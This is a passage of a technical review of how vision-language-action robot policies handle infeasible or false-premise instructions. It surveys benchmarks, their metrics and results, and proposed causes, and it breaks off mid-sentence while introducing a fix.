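# Detecting and correcting infeasible instructions in vision-language-action robot policies

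## Robot policies that follow language, and instructions they cannot carry out

In robotics, a policy chooses the next action based on the current situation. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. Given the instruction "open the top drawer", for example, the network outputs arm movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) gave this family of models its name. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) described a VLA policy that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes at a time in homes absent from its training data.

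People also give instructions that do not match what is in front of the robot. They ask for a mug that is in the dishwasher, or for the safe when the only thing on the table is a jar. In these cases the policy receives an image and a sentence as usual, but the usual training does not specify what it should output.

### How a sentence becomes a movement

At each call, the policy receives one or more camera images, the instruction, and the robot's own state (proprioception), which consists of its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), a later model in the same line as the kitchen cleaner, a chunk consists of joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or time runs out. One complete run from a given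 starting state is called a rollout.

Builders usually start from a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web data to caption pictures and answer questions about them. They then fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on robot data. The hope is that what the model picked up about mugs and drawers on the web will carry over to the arm. The robot data consist of demonstrations: recordings of an arm going through a task under the control of a person or a planning program, each with a sentence that describes the task. The network learns to imitate them. Black and colleagues write the standard objective as

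$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\, o_t,\, \ell) \sim D} \; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ (images and joint state), $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the demonstrated chunk, $D$ is the collection of demonstrations and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the demonstrated chunk given the observation and the instruction. The formula has no term for whether the instruction makes sense, and every $\ell$ in an ordinary $D$ describes something the robot went on to do.

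Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that a demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some data pipelines also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data therefore contain no examples of holding still in response to an instruction. A policy trained on such data outputs an action chunk for every input, whether it is a proper request, part of someone else's conversation or a request for an object that is not in the scene.

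The output side can be just as restrictive. Brohan and colleagues divide each dimension of movement into 256 bins and write each bin as a token, the unit of text that a language model produces, so a movement of the arm becomes a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". When the prompt is a robot task, they let the model choose only among valid action tokens. The same network can answer a question about a picture in plain English, but during a robot task it cannot output the words "there is no mug". It can end the episode with one of its action tokens, but that token stands for successful completion.

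Many later designs generate movements in a separate part of the network because, as *Pri4R* (2026) explains, an ordinary vision-language model cannot output action chunks. Builders therefore attach a component, often a small one, that turns the model's internal representations into motion. Black and colleagues also keep a text output. Their model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces movements for it. The movement stage never receives the original instruction, so if the text stage writes "pick up the mug" when the table is empty, the mistake carries over into the movements. The text stage could object to such an instruction instead, if it were trained to do so.

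### The test beds

Most experiments on such instructions run in simulation, and three test beds recur. *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) has 100 hand-built tasks for a Franka Panda arm on a table, ranging from touching a target to opening an oven and putting a tray in it. Motion-planning software can generate as many demonstrations as a researcher wants, and each task variation has text descriptions.

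*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) uses a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and three coloured blocks. It defines 34 tasks in four versions of this scene, and in its long tests the robot receives five instructions in a row.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 tasks in four suites, with 50 demonstrations per task from people steering the arm by hand. The LIBERO-Goal suite is especially relevant here because its ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, so an experimenter can change only the instruction.

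All three benchmarks were made to measure competence. LIBERO's simulator checks goal predicates, which are statements about the scene such as Open(X) or On(A, B), and ends the rollout when they all hold. RLBench gives a reward only on completion. Mees and colleagues state that they include only feasible task sequences. With this kind of scoring, a robot that correctly refuses to move gets the same zero as one that drops the bowl, so researchers who study refusal have had to add impossible instructions and a way to score the responses.

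### False premises

*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that is told "Bring me the red mug on the kitchen table" when there is no such mug. This is a false-premise instruction, which assumes an object, attribute or condition that the scene does not have. The false part may be the noun (there is no mug anywhere), the adjective (the mug is blue) or the place (the mug is on the shelf).

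False-premise instructions are one kind of infeasible instruction, which is any instruction that a given robot cannot carry out in the current scene. For example, "Put the keyboard inside the cup", from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), is infeasible even though both objects are on the desk. An instruction that the robot can carry out is called valid.

The idea comes from research on question answering. *Question Relevance in VQA* (2016) studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. It distinguished non-visual questions, which have nothing to do with pictures, from visual questions whose premise is false for the given picture, such as a question about the dog's collar when the photograph shows no dog. Its models detected non-visual questions with 92% accuracy and false-premise questions with 74%. That gap makes sense because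 a model can often recognize a non-visual question from its wording alone but must compare the question with the image to detect a false premise.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to a reading-comprehension test. Crowdworkers wrote them to look answerable from a given paragraph. A strong system scored 66% on the new test, down from 86% on the earlier version, which had only answerable questions.

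*Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) later gave the clearest account of what a premise is. "How many eyes does the sun have?" rests on a false premise because it assumes that the sun has eyes. "Does the sun have eyes?" asks about that fact instead of assuming it. Language models mostly answered correctly when asked about such facts directly, but still failed on questions that assumed the opposite. An instruction to a robot resembles the question about the number of eyes. "Bring me the red mug" assumes that there is a red mug, so it doesn't invite a no the way "Is there a red mug on the table?" does.

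Missing objects are harder to identify for a robot than in a paragraph or a photograph, because an object out of view may still be in the room. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate through buildings, tests robots on instructions to find objects that are missing from the named room. One look isn't enough to establish that an object is missing, so the robot has to explore before it may output NOT-FOUND. Tabletop scenes are easier because most of the table is in view from the start, although a block can still be hidden in the drawer in CALVIN.

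### Ambiguous, harmful and difficult instructions

Three other kinds of problem instruction are easy to confuse with a false premise. One is the ambiguous instruction, which could refer to several things in the scene, whereas a false-premise instruction refers to something that isn't there. Yeke and colleagues give the example "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" for a table with several wooden blocks. The robot could obey in several ways but lacks the information to choose. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) likewise labels ambiguous and physically infeasible instructions as separate failure modes.

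A robot can usually carry out a harmful instruction. For example, nothing in the scene stops an arm from putting a metal tray in the microwave and switching it on. The reason to refuse is what would happen next, and the robot needs some knowledge of hazards to predict that. Yeke and colleagues therefore exclude harmful instructions and keep to benign ones, but *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes them.

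A difficult instruction is still valid, and the robot should attempt it even if it is long, oddly phrased, or requires a grasp that the policy fails nine times in ten. Song and colleagues test for this directly by mixing defective instructions with unfamiliar rewordings of instructions that the robot can execute. Without the rewordings, a policy that refused every unfamiliar sentence would look excellent. Abstaining on a valid instruction is a false rejection, and any claim about refusal should include a count of these.

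### In-domain and out-of-domain

Hsieh and colleagues divide false premises into two types. An in-domain false premise names an absent but plausible object from a related task. If the user asks the robot to close the blue safe when there is a jar in front of it, the model should reply, "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" An out-of-domain false premise is absurd for the task. If the user, facing a drawer, says "open the top elephant", the model should reply that it could not find an elephant, and the exchange ends there.

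These replies show the three things researchers in this area measure. Detection is classifying the instruction as infeasible, in words, by a special token or by a score. Correction is offering a feasible alternative, here the jar. Abstention is withholding the movement, which a robot can do by refusing, asking a question or holding still.

The term "out-of-domain" is misleading here, because in machine learning it normally describes inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hsieh and colleagues put out-of-domain false premises into about a fifth of their training episodes, so the model has seen absurd requests before it is tested on one about an elephant. A high score on these requests therefore doesn't show that the model can handle a kind of request it never saw in training.

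The line between the two types is also less clear than the examples of the safe and the elephant suggest. Hsieh and colleagues list "I don't see a tree in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" among the replies to in-domain false premises. But they describe in-domain objects as similar in shape and plausible in context, and a tree is neither when the task is to close a jar, so it seems to belong to the same type as the elephant.

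They also use a working rule that in-domain nouns occur somewhere in their RLBench scenes and out-of-domain nouns, such as "sofa" or "durian", never do. The rule would justify counting the tree as in-domain only if one of the scenes has a tree in it. None of the nine tasks they use involves one, though the full set of RLBench tasks does include watering a plant. Conversely, "Open the top chicken" appears as an out-of-domain request, even though the robot takes chicken off the grill in another of the nine tasks. "Take the drawer off the grill" counts as in-domain, though it is hardly more sensible than the elephant request.

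In practice, the label mostly records which list a noun came from and which reply goes with it. The choice of reply is partly a convention, since "Do you mean the drawer?" would also be a reasonable answer to the elephant instruction when a single drawer is in view. Separate scores for the two types are best read as scores on two lists of nouns. They are weak evidence of whether a policy handles plausible mistakes better than silly ones.

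### Three classifications and a definition

Other groups classify defective instructions differently. Song and colleagues extend CALVIN with RAMA, a benchmark whose defective instructions fall into six dimensions. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) builds on LIBERO and distinguishes four families of conflict. RoboAbstention, by Yeke and colleagues, has eight categories and uses photographs from real robotics datasets. It is designed for planners, which are vision-language models that turn an instruction into steps for a separate policy to execute. The table aligns the categories by what is wrong with the instruction. A dash means the scheme has no category for that fault.

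| What is wrong | RAMA (Song and colleagues) | ConflictVLA-Bench (Hou and colleagues) | RoboAbstention (Yeke and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is absent | Semantic | Object grounding | Missing referent |
| No object has the named colour or texture | Visual | Object grounding | Missing referent |
| No object has the named shape or size | Physical | Object grounding | Missing referent |
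| A spatial relation taken for granted is false | – | Spatial relation | – |
| The requested state already holds | – | – | False premise |
| The action is impossible for these objects or this robot | Motion | Physical feasibility | Physical infeasibility; missing capability |
| The demands contradict each other | – | Instruction-internal | Contradictory instructions |
| The target or goal is unclear, or a matter of taste | – | – | Ambiguous referent; underspecified intent; subjective intent |
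| Obeying would be dangerous | Safety | – | – |
| The request is unrelated or nonsensical | Out-of-context | – | – |

Two of the names have different meanings across the benchmarks. "Physical" in RAMA means that no object of the named shape or size is present, while in the other two benchmarks it means an action that physics or the scene rules out. "False premise" is much narrower in RoboAbstention than in Hsieh and colleagues' *Do What?*, covering only requests for a state that already holds, such as "turn off the monitor" when the monitor is off. RoboAbstention puts the missing red mug, the standard false premise elsewhere, under "missing referent". Its false-premise score and a score from *Do What?* therefore measure different abilities.

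The rows also differ in the evidence a robot would need to recognize the problem. It could identify "Give me the red wooden block without touching it", one of Yeke and colleagues' contradictory instructions, as infeasible from the wording alone. To detect that an object is absent, it would have to compare the sentence with the image. For the keyboard and the cup, it would also have to estimate size.

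Some studies distinguish only between instructions that refer to missing things and instructions that ask for impossible actions. Jang and colleagues use one set of instructions that name absent objects and another set that ask for impossible actions with objects that are present. *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026) uses the label "undefined" for an instruction that mentions a missing object or target, and "blocked" for one where obstacles close off every collision-free path to a necessary step. A blocked instruction becomes valid once the obstacles are removed, so feasibility depends on the scene as well as the wording.

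Hou and colleagues supply a formal definition that covers most of the table. A task consists of an instruction $x$, a scene $E$ and a starting state $s_0$. From these they derive three sets of conditions. $P(x)$ contains what the instruction presupposes and what it demands, $W(E, s_0)$ contains the relevant facts about the scene at the start, and $C(E)$ contains the physical constraints, including what can be done with each object. The task is premise-conflicting when no feasible execution that starts from $s_0$ satisfies every condition in

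$$P(x) \cup W(E, s_0) \cup C(E)$$

and it is premise-consistent otherwise. For the red mug, $P(x)$ includes "a red mug is on the table at the start", $W(E, s_0)$ includes "no red mug is on the table at the start", and no movement of any arm can make both true.

Each condition in the definition applies to a particular moment. Without that detail, "open the drawer" would conflict with a scene in which the drawer is closed, even though the drawer only has to be open at the end. Hou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their spatial family, which includes only relations that must already hold before the robot acts and excludes those the action is supposed to bring about.

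The definition covers every feasible execution, regardless of what a given policy is good at, so a difficult instruction is still consistent. A harmful instruction is also consistent if the robot could physically carry it out. Ambiguous instructions are less clear-cut. If three wooden blocks are on the table, pushing any of them to the edge would seem to satisfy "move the wooden block". But if "the" is read as a claim that there is only one wooden block, the instruction has a false premise.

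The oddest case is a request to turn off a monitor that is already off. Taken literally, the request conflicts with the scene because it presupposes that the monitor is on. But the state the user wants already exists, and a LIBERO-style goal check, which tests only whether the monitor is off, would count the task as a success even if the robot never moved.

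## What policies do with an impossible instruction when they were not trained to refuse

A policy fails a goal check whether it refuses the instruction or fumbles the grasp. ConflictVLA-Bench, by Hou and colleagues, distinguishes the two cases by comparing the arm's movements under an impossible instruction with the same policy's movements under a valid one.

### A valid partner for every impossible instruction

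Hou and colleagues started from 40 LIBERO tasks. For each task, they extracted the objects and goal predicates, then altered the instruction so that at least one premise failed, leaving the scene unchanged. Each altered instruction contradicts itself, names an object that isn't there, assumes a false spatial relation, or asks for something physically impossible. It may involve one or more manipulation steps and one or more faults. They inspected every case by hand and dropped the defective ones, such as a conflict about a "missing" object that was actually in the scene, which left 1,413 base conflicts.

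Each conflict comes in two versions, one with the plain instruction and one with an added prompt to check the premises, for a total of 2,826 conflict tasks. Every policy attempts each task from five starting states, producing 14,130 conflict rollouts. Each conflict rollout is paired with a valid rollout, in which the same policy attempts the original task from the same starting state with the same kind of prompt. One valid rollout can be paired with many conflict rollouts, so 400 valid rollouts are enough.

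Hou and colleagues ran the published LIBERO versions of the eight policies unchanged. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST output movements as tokens, as RT-2 does, while OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ output continuous values. VLA-JEPA and UniVLA draw on world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change. GR00T N1.7 is a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia.

### Measuring the path as well as the outcome

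The main outcome measure is the reference goal success rate (RGSR), the share of conflict rollouts that complete the original task anyway. For $N$ pairs of rollouts,

$$\mathrm{RGSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^-$$

where $y_i^-$ is 1 if conflict rollout $i$ reaches the original goal and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the only bowl is black, the instruction asks for the white bowl on the plate, and the policy puts the black bowl there. That rollout counts as 1. A high rate is direct evidence that the policy carried on regardless. A low rate is ambiguous, which is why the benchmark has three further measures of how the arm moved.

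The target approach ratio (TAR) compares how far the gripper closed in on the original object. Let $d_{i,t}$ be the distance at step $t$ between the gripper and the nearest object that the original task manipulates, with a plus sign for the valid rollout and a minus sign for the conflict rollout. Then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$A_i^{\pm} = \max\left(d_{i,0}^{\pm} - \min_t d_{i,t}^{\pm},\; 0\right), \qquad \mathrm{TAR}_i = \min\left(1,\; \frac{A_i^-}{A_i^+}\right)$$

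Trajectory similarity compares the two paths of the gripper. A procedure called dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the paths in time until they line up as closely as possible. If $\bar{g}_i$ is the average gap between the aligned points in metres, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{TS}_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\bar{g}_i}{0.10}\right)$$

so identical paths score 1 and paths 10 cm apart score 0.37. The early version of the measure uses only the first 20 actions.

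Action magnitude suppression (AMS) asks whether the policy commanded smaller movements. It divides each of the six motion commands (three for position, three for rotation) by its typical size in the valid rollout, and averages the overall size of these scaled commands over the rollout. With $I_i$ for that average,

$$\mathrm{AMS}_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{I_i^-}{I_i^+}\right)$$

In the white bowl example, the gripper starts 40 cm from the bowl in both rollouts. Under the valid instruction it gets within 5 cm, an approach of 35 cm. Under the impossible instruction it gets within 12 cm and closes on air, an approach of 28 cm. The target approach ratio is 28/35, or 0.80. If the paths lie 2 cm apart on average over the first 20 actions, early similarity is $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. If the average command size is 1.8 under the impossible instruction and 2.0 under the valid one, suppression is 0.10.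 The goal check records a failure, but the other three measures show that the arm still went for the bowl. An arm that received only zero-motion commands would have a target approach ratio of 0 and a suppression of 1.

Early similarity is the weakest of the three measures, because even a motionless arm can score well on it. If the arm in the valid rollout moves 10 cm in a straight line at a steady speed during those 20 actions, an arm that never moves is 5 cm away on average and scores at least 0.61. This is a good reason to read the measures together, as Hou and colleagues recommend.

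### Results for eight policies

The table gives the averages in percent for plain instructions, without the premise-check prompt.

| Policy | Success on valid instructions | Original goal completed under conflict | Target approach | Early similarity | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 27.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 6.7 |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.1 | 57.6 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 8.0 |
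| $\pi_0$-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 10.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.5 | 77.2 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 6.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 10.1 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 89.6 | 87.6 | 13.2 |
| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 9.5 |

Given an impossible instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed the original task in 77.2% of rollouts. OpenVLA mostly started the original task too, but completed it in only 22.5%. Its target approach was 76.5%, so its gripper typically covered about three quarters of the usual distance toward the original object. Completion rates alone therefore make OpenVLA look more cautious than it was.

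For every policy, similarity over the whole path (47.1% to 74.4%) was lower than early similarity, so the rollouts began much like their valid partners and drifted away later. The high target approach shows that the arm moved toward the original object in most rollouts. Without that measure, the same drop could have come from an arm that held still while the valid arm moved away from it. Hou and colleagues can't say what caused the drift, but it fits a familiar movement that goes wrong during localization or grasping.

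Some of these failures could come from policies that would have failed at the valid task too. To account for this, Hou and colleagues look separately at pairs in which the valid rollout succeeded. The conflict rollout failed in 23.0% of these pairs for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 76.7% for OpenVLA, with the other policies in between. In these failures, the average target approach was still 58.6% to 74.1%, depending on the policy, and action suppression was only 13.3% to 37.0%. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence, in which the policy keeps pursuing the original task but doesn't complete it.

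"Persistence" describes a tendency across many rollouts, and Hou and colleagues set no threshold above which a single rollout counts as persistence. The failures vary widely. For every policy, the top quarter of failures had a target approach of about 90% or more, while in others the arm went somewhere else. Only a minority of failures can have been refusals in which the arm stayed still. A motionless rollout has a suppression of 100%, so $\pi_0$'s average suppression of 13.3% means that at most 13.3% of its failures were motionless throughout. For OpenVLA, which had the highest average, the limit is 37.0%.

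### Which kinds of conflict change behaviour

Averaged over the eight policies, the four families gave these results, again in percent.

| Conflict | Original goal completed | Drop from valid success (points) | Target approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction contradicts itself | 69.9 | 20.6 | 93.8 |
| An object is absent | 64.3 | 25.5 | 92.3 |
| A spatial relation is false | 51.0 | 38.7 | 80.3 |
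| The action is physically impossible | 46.6 | 45.0 | 79.5 |

Self-contradiction changed behaviour least, and it is the only one of these faults that a policy could detect from the instruction alone. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the original task in 93.8% of rollouts with self-contradictory instructions, compared with 95.0% with the matched valid instructions. A likely reason is that a self-contradictory instruction can still contain the wording of the original task. Instructions that refer to absent objects, the standard false premise, had the next smallest effect.

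The other results don't suggest that policies have some sense of what is physically possible, despite the larger drops for spatial and physical conflicts. Average action suppression was between 10.6% and 12.7% in all four families, so the arm moved almost as vigorously under a physical conflict as under a verbal one. The ranking of the families by task completion also varies by policy. $\pi_0$-FAST completed the original task in 68.6% of spatial conflicts but only 20.8% of physical ones, whereas OpenVLA-OFT completed it more often in physical conflicts.

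Unfamiliar wording could also explain part of every drop. The valid instruction in each pair always uses the ordinary task, and the benchmark has no valid instructions with equally unfamiliar wording. A policy that performs poorly whenever the wording is new would show a sizeable drop without detecting any conflict.

### Asking the policy to check

The premise-check prompt instructs the policy to verify the task's premises and suppress execution if it finds a conflict. If the prompt worked, target approach and both similarity scores would be lower when there was a conflict, and action suppression would be higher. Hou and colleagues found lower target approach in four of the eight policies, lower early similarity in three, lower full-path similarity in four and higher suppression in four. No policy changed in the right direction on all four measures.

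With the prompt, $\pi_0$-FAST and OpenVLA completed the original task less often under conflict, by 20.8 and 5.4 points, but both lost more success than that on valid instructions, so the prompt seems to have disrupted them in general. These policies learned from sentences paired with movements. Their training data pairs no movement with a request to check something, so the request may just act as extra unfamiliar input.

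### Is the cause a lack of examples of holding still?

ConflictVLA-Bench measures behaviour but does not establish its cause. One proposed cause is the lack of demonstrations of a robot holding still. Consistent with this, Jang and colleagues found that policies start moving even without an instruction.

A lack of training examples of holding still does not seem to be the whole explanation, because adding such examples when fine-tuning GR00T N1.7 did not help. Jang and colleagues replaced about 15% of the fine-tuning instructions with inputs that specify no task, such as an empty string or random letters, and set the correct action to no movement. They then gave the policy instructions that named absent objects. The rate of non-starts (rollouts in which the arm stays within 5 cm of its starting position, touches nothing and completes nothing) was 0.0% in all three training runs. The policy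 completed one of the scene's tasks in 66% to 70% of rollouts, compared with 63.5% for a version trained without the extra examples.

So a general lack of examples of holding still in the training data can't be the full explanation. The policy learned to hold still when the input doesn't look like an instruction, and "put the *absent object* on the plate" does look like one. A narrower explanation is that training may lack examples of well-formed instructions that are impossible to carry out in the scene. This experiment doesn't test that explanation, because none of its examples of holding still included such an instruction.

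### Do scenes give the task away?

Another proposed cause is that in many training sets, the policy can identify the task from the image alone. In the LIBERO-Object suite, for example, each target object appears with its own arrangement of other objects. A policy that recognizes the arrangement can ignore the instruction and still get a perfect score.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested policies without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.2% of LIBERO-Object rollouts without language, almost the same as with it. In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, its success rate fell from 97.9% to 10.0%. The gap between the two suites was smaller for $\pi_{0.5}$, which succeeded without language in 56.6% of LIBERO-Object rollouts and 10.2% of LIBERO-Goal rollouts.

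Swapping instructions gives a more direct test. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, kept the starting state fixed and gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. The policy completed the requested task in 97% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal but in only 0% to 1% on LIBERO-Object, where it carried out the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of rollouts. A single policy trained on all the suites showed the same difference between these two, so separate training doesn't explain it.

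Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, extended the test to other policies and to a real robot. They changed "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to ask for the milk, which was also visible and within reach. They tested $\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which combine control with learning to predict video. On LIBERO-Object, all four went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of rollouts. In six real scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ did so in 80.8% of rollouts and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

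The studies differ on how often $\pi_{0.5}$ still performs the original task after the instruction changes. On LIBERO-Object, Jiang and colleagues found that it completed the newly requested task in 11.5% of rollouts and the original one in 69.5%. Xie and Alanwar found 28% and 30%, and in the remaining 42% it completed neither. The two groups chose their replacement instructions differently, which may account for some of the gap. In both studies, $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the new instruction far less often than it would if the instruction determined which task it performed.

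These results link the behaviour to the training scenes but don't prove that the scenes cause it. To test for causation, Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square painted in the corner of every training image, using one colour for each task, so that the image alone identified the task. When the instruction conflicted with the square, the resulting policy followed the instruction in 92% of rollouts, against 93% for a control policy trained without the squares. If the scenes caused the behaviour, the policy should have started to ignore the instruction. With unreadable instructions, it completed the task indicated by the square only 7% to 8% of the time.

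Their explanation is that the base model could already use language, so the policy could fit the data using the instruction before it needed to learn about the squares. If so, a scene that reveals the task causes the problem only if the network also learns the visual cue early, as it apparently does with the layout of familiar objects.

### Following instructions without checking them

Scene cues that give away the task can explain only part of how policies respond to impossible instructions. They explain why a policy hands over the ketchup when a person asks for the milk. But on LIBERO-Goal, where policies do use the instruction, this explanation predicts that an impossible instruction should at least disrupt their behavior.

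*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICBench, a test that changes a few words of an ordinary LIBERO instruction so that the scene can't satisfy it. For example, "pick up the black bowl" becomes "pick up the white bowl" when there is no white bowl, and "on the plate" becomes "on the black plate". Another variant has the robot put a bottle under a cabinet, where it can't fit. Zhang and colleagues ran three policies on 30 tasks, with 50 rollouts for each variant.

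On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 98.0% of rollouts with normal instructions. It still did so in 97.8% when the instruction gave the object a false colour, and in 90.2% when it gave an impossible spatial relation. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the three rates were 97.6%, 93.8% and 93.6%. The older $\pi_0$ was more affected, and its rate fell from 95.8% to 76.4% with impossible spatial relations. These rates are higher than most of those in ConflictVLA-Bench, probably because ICBench deliberately keeps its changes small.

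The same architecture followed a swapped instruction 97% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, but making an instruction false had almost no effect on its behaviour. These findings are compatible if the policy uses the instruction only to select one of the tasks it was trained on. In "Put the white bowl on the plate", the words "bowl" and "plate" are enough to pick the right movement out of ten. When the scene has only one bowl, training doesn't reward the policy for checking whether the bowl's colour matches the adjective.

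Jang and colleagues also found that two GR00T N1.7 checkpoints followed feasible instructions well but did not refuse impossible ones. When given the instruction for another task in the scene, the checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of rollouts. When told to do something impossible with objects that were present, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", they never held still, and they completed one of the ten known tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of rollouts.

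Jiang and colleagues ran a harsher test, replacing nouns at random with words such as "volcano" and "umbrella". On LIBERO-Object, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed the original task in 96.6% of rollouts, against 98.2% normally. On LIBERO-Goal, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 81.5%, and FastWAM's fell from 97.0% to 49.0%. These figures overstate how much the policies ignore instructions, because the procedure replaces only nouns on a list of 45, which includes "basket" but neither "ketchup" nor "stove". "Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" therefore still contains "ketchup", and "turn on the stove" doesn't change at all. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the original LIBERO-Goal task in 11.7% of rollouts and the original LIBERO-Object task in 64.9%.

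### Do visual habits override language?

The most common explanation in this literature is that a familiar scene triggers the movement the policy learned for it, whatever the instruction says. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told policies to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, but replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup. The arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm went to where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". Zhou and colleagues illustrate these cases with pictures but don't report how often they occurred.

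LIBERO-CF, a benchmark by Fang and colleagues, gives policies new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. The researchers compared rollouts in the original scenes with rollouts without the object that the policy had learned to manipulate there. Removing that object raised the share of rollouts in which the gripper touched the requested object from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over three policies, and doubled the success rate from 20.0% to 40.0%. The familiar object had evidently been drawing the arm away from the requested one.

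Even with the rival object removed, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 31.9% of rollouts. The grasp at empty air in LIBERO-PRO suggests why, since an arm that reaches for a place with no object can't be guided only by what it currently sees. When Zhou and colleagues also moved the target objects, the arm tended to reach for the old location. The success of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, while $\pi_{0.5}$ lasted until about 0.4. A memorized trajectory explains this better than too much attention to the image.

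The claim that vision overrides language may be too simple. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues for the opposite failure, in which shortcuts based on the instruction override visual input. *DeRail* (2026), which studies instructions that change in the middle of a task, compares disturbances to the instruction with disturbances to the visual input. When the instruction changed, policies often continued with a recognizable manipulation, though LingBot-VA grasped an object that belonged to a different task. When the visual input changed, the gripper drifted or moved erratically. These policies need vision to move sensibly at all, so their greater sensitivity to bad images doesn't by itself show that they follow the image over the instruction when the two conflict.

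### The target is encoded, but a mismatch may not be

The policies still encode a changed instruction when they fail to follow it, as when the instruction names the milk and the arm reaches for the ketchup. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the instruction was lost before it could affect the network's output. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal values. From the network's representation of the instruction, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning.

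This result rules out the idea that the object's name gets lost, but the test was easy to pass. The probes read the part of the network that processes the instruction, where one would expect the name to leave a trace. They tested for which object the person had requested and which scene the robot was in, but a refusal depends on whether the requested object is in the scene. A policy could encode both "white bowl" and the scene without computing that the scene has no white bowl.

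Jiang and colleagues then measured how much each input contributes to action generation in $\pi_{0.5}$. The words of the instruction accounted for 25.6% to 27.9% of the measured contribution on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated two-arm benchmark. Images or the robot's own state contributed more. In one example, they changed the requested object from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the network's attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm grasped it.

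The contribution scores need some caution because an input with a small share can still affect success considerably. On RoboTwin, the instruction's share for $\pi_{0.5}$ was only 1.7%, but replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut the policy's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%.

Fine-tuning on robot data also seems to contribute to the failure. Before fine-tuning, the internal representations of instructions in $\pi_{0.5}$ grouped by requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, although the object's name was still recoverable. This change is consistent with the LIBERO-Object results and with the idea that fine-tuning on predictable scenes taught the network to organize its behaviour around scenes. Jiang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the change causes the failure. Reversing the regrouping and observing how the arm then behaves would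 provide stronger evidence.

The evidence favours a combination of causes. Predictable scenes and memorized movements explain well why policies disobey feasible instructions, but not why policies that do follow instructions, such as those on LIBERO-Goal, also act on impossible ones. The most plausible explanation for this is that ordinary training never rewards checking what an instruction assumes against the scene, since the two always agree in the training data.

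### Better obedience is not refusal

The LIBERO-CF and ICBench studies each propose a fix that can be applied to an existing policy. Neither fix has been shown to make a policy refuse, and the LIBERO-CF fix isn't meant to.

Fang and colleagues call their method Counterfactual Action Guidance. It computes two action chunks from the same images, $a_{\text{cond}}$ with the instruction and $a_{\text{uncond}}$ without it, and exaggerates the difference:

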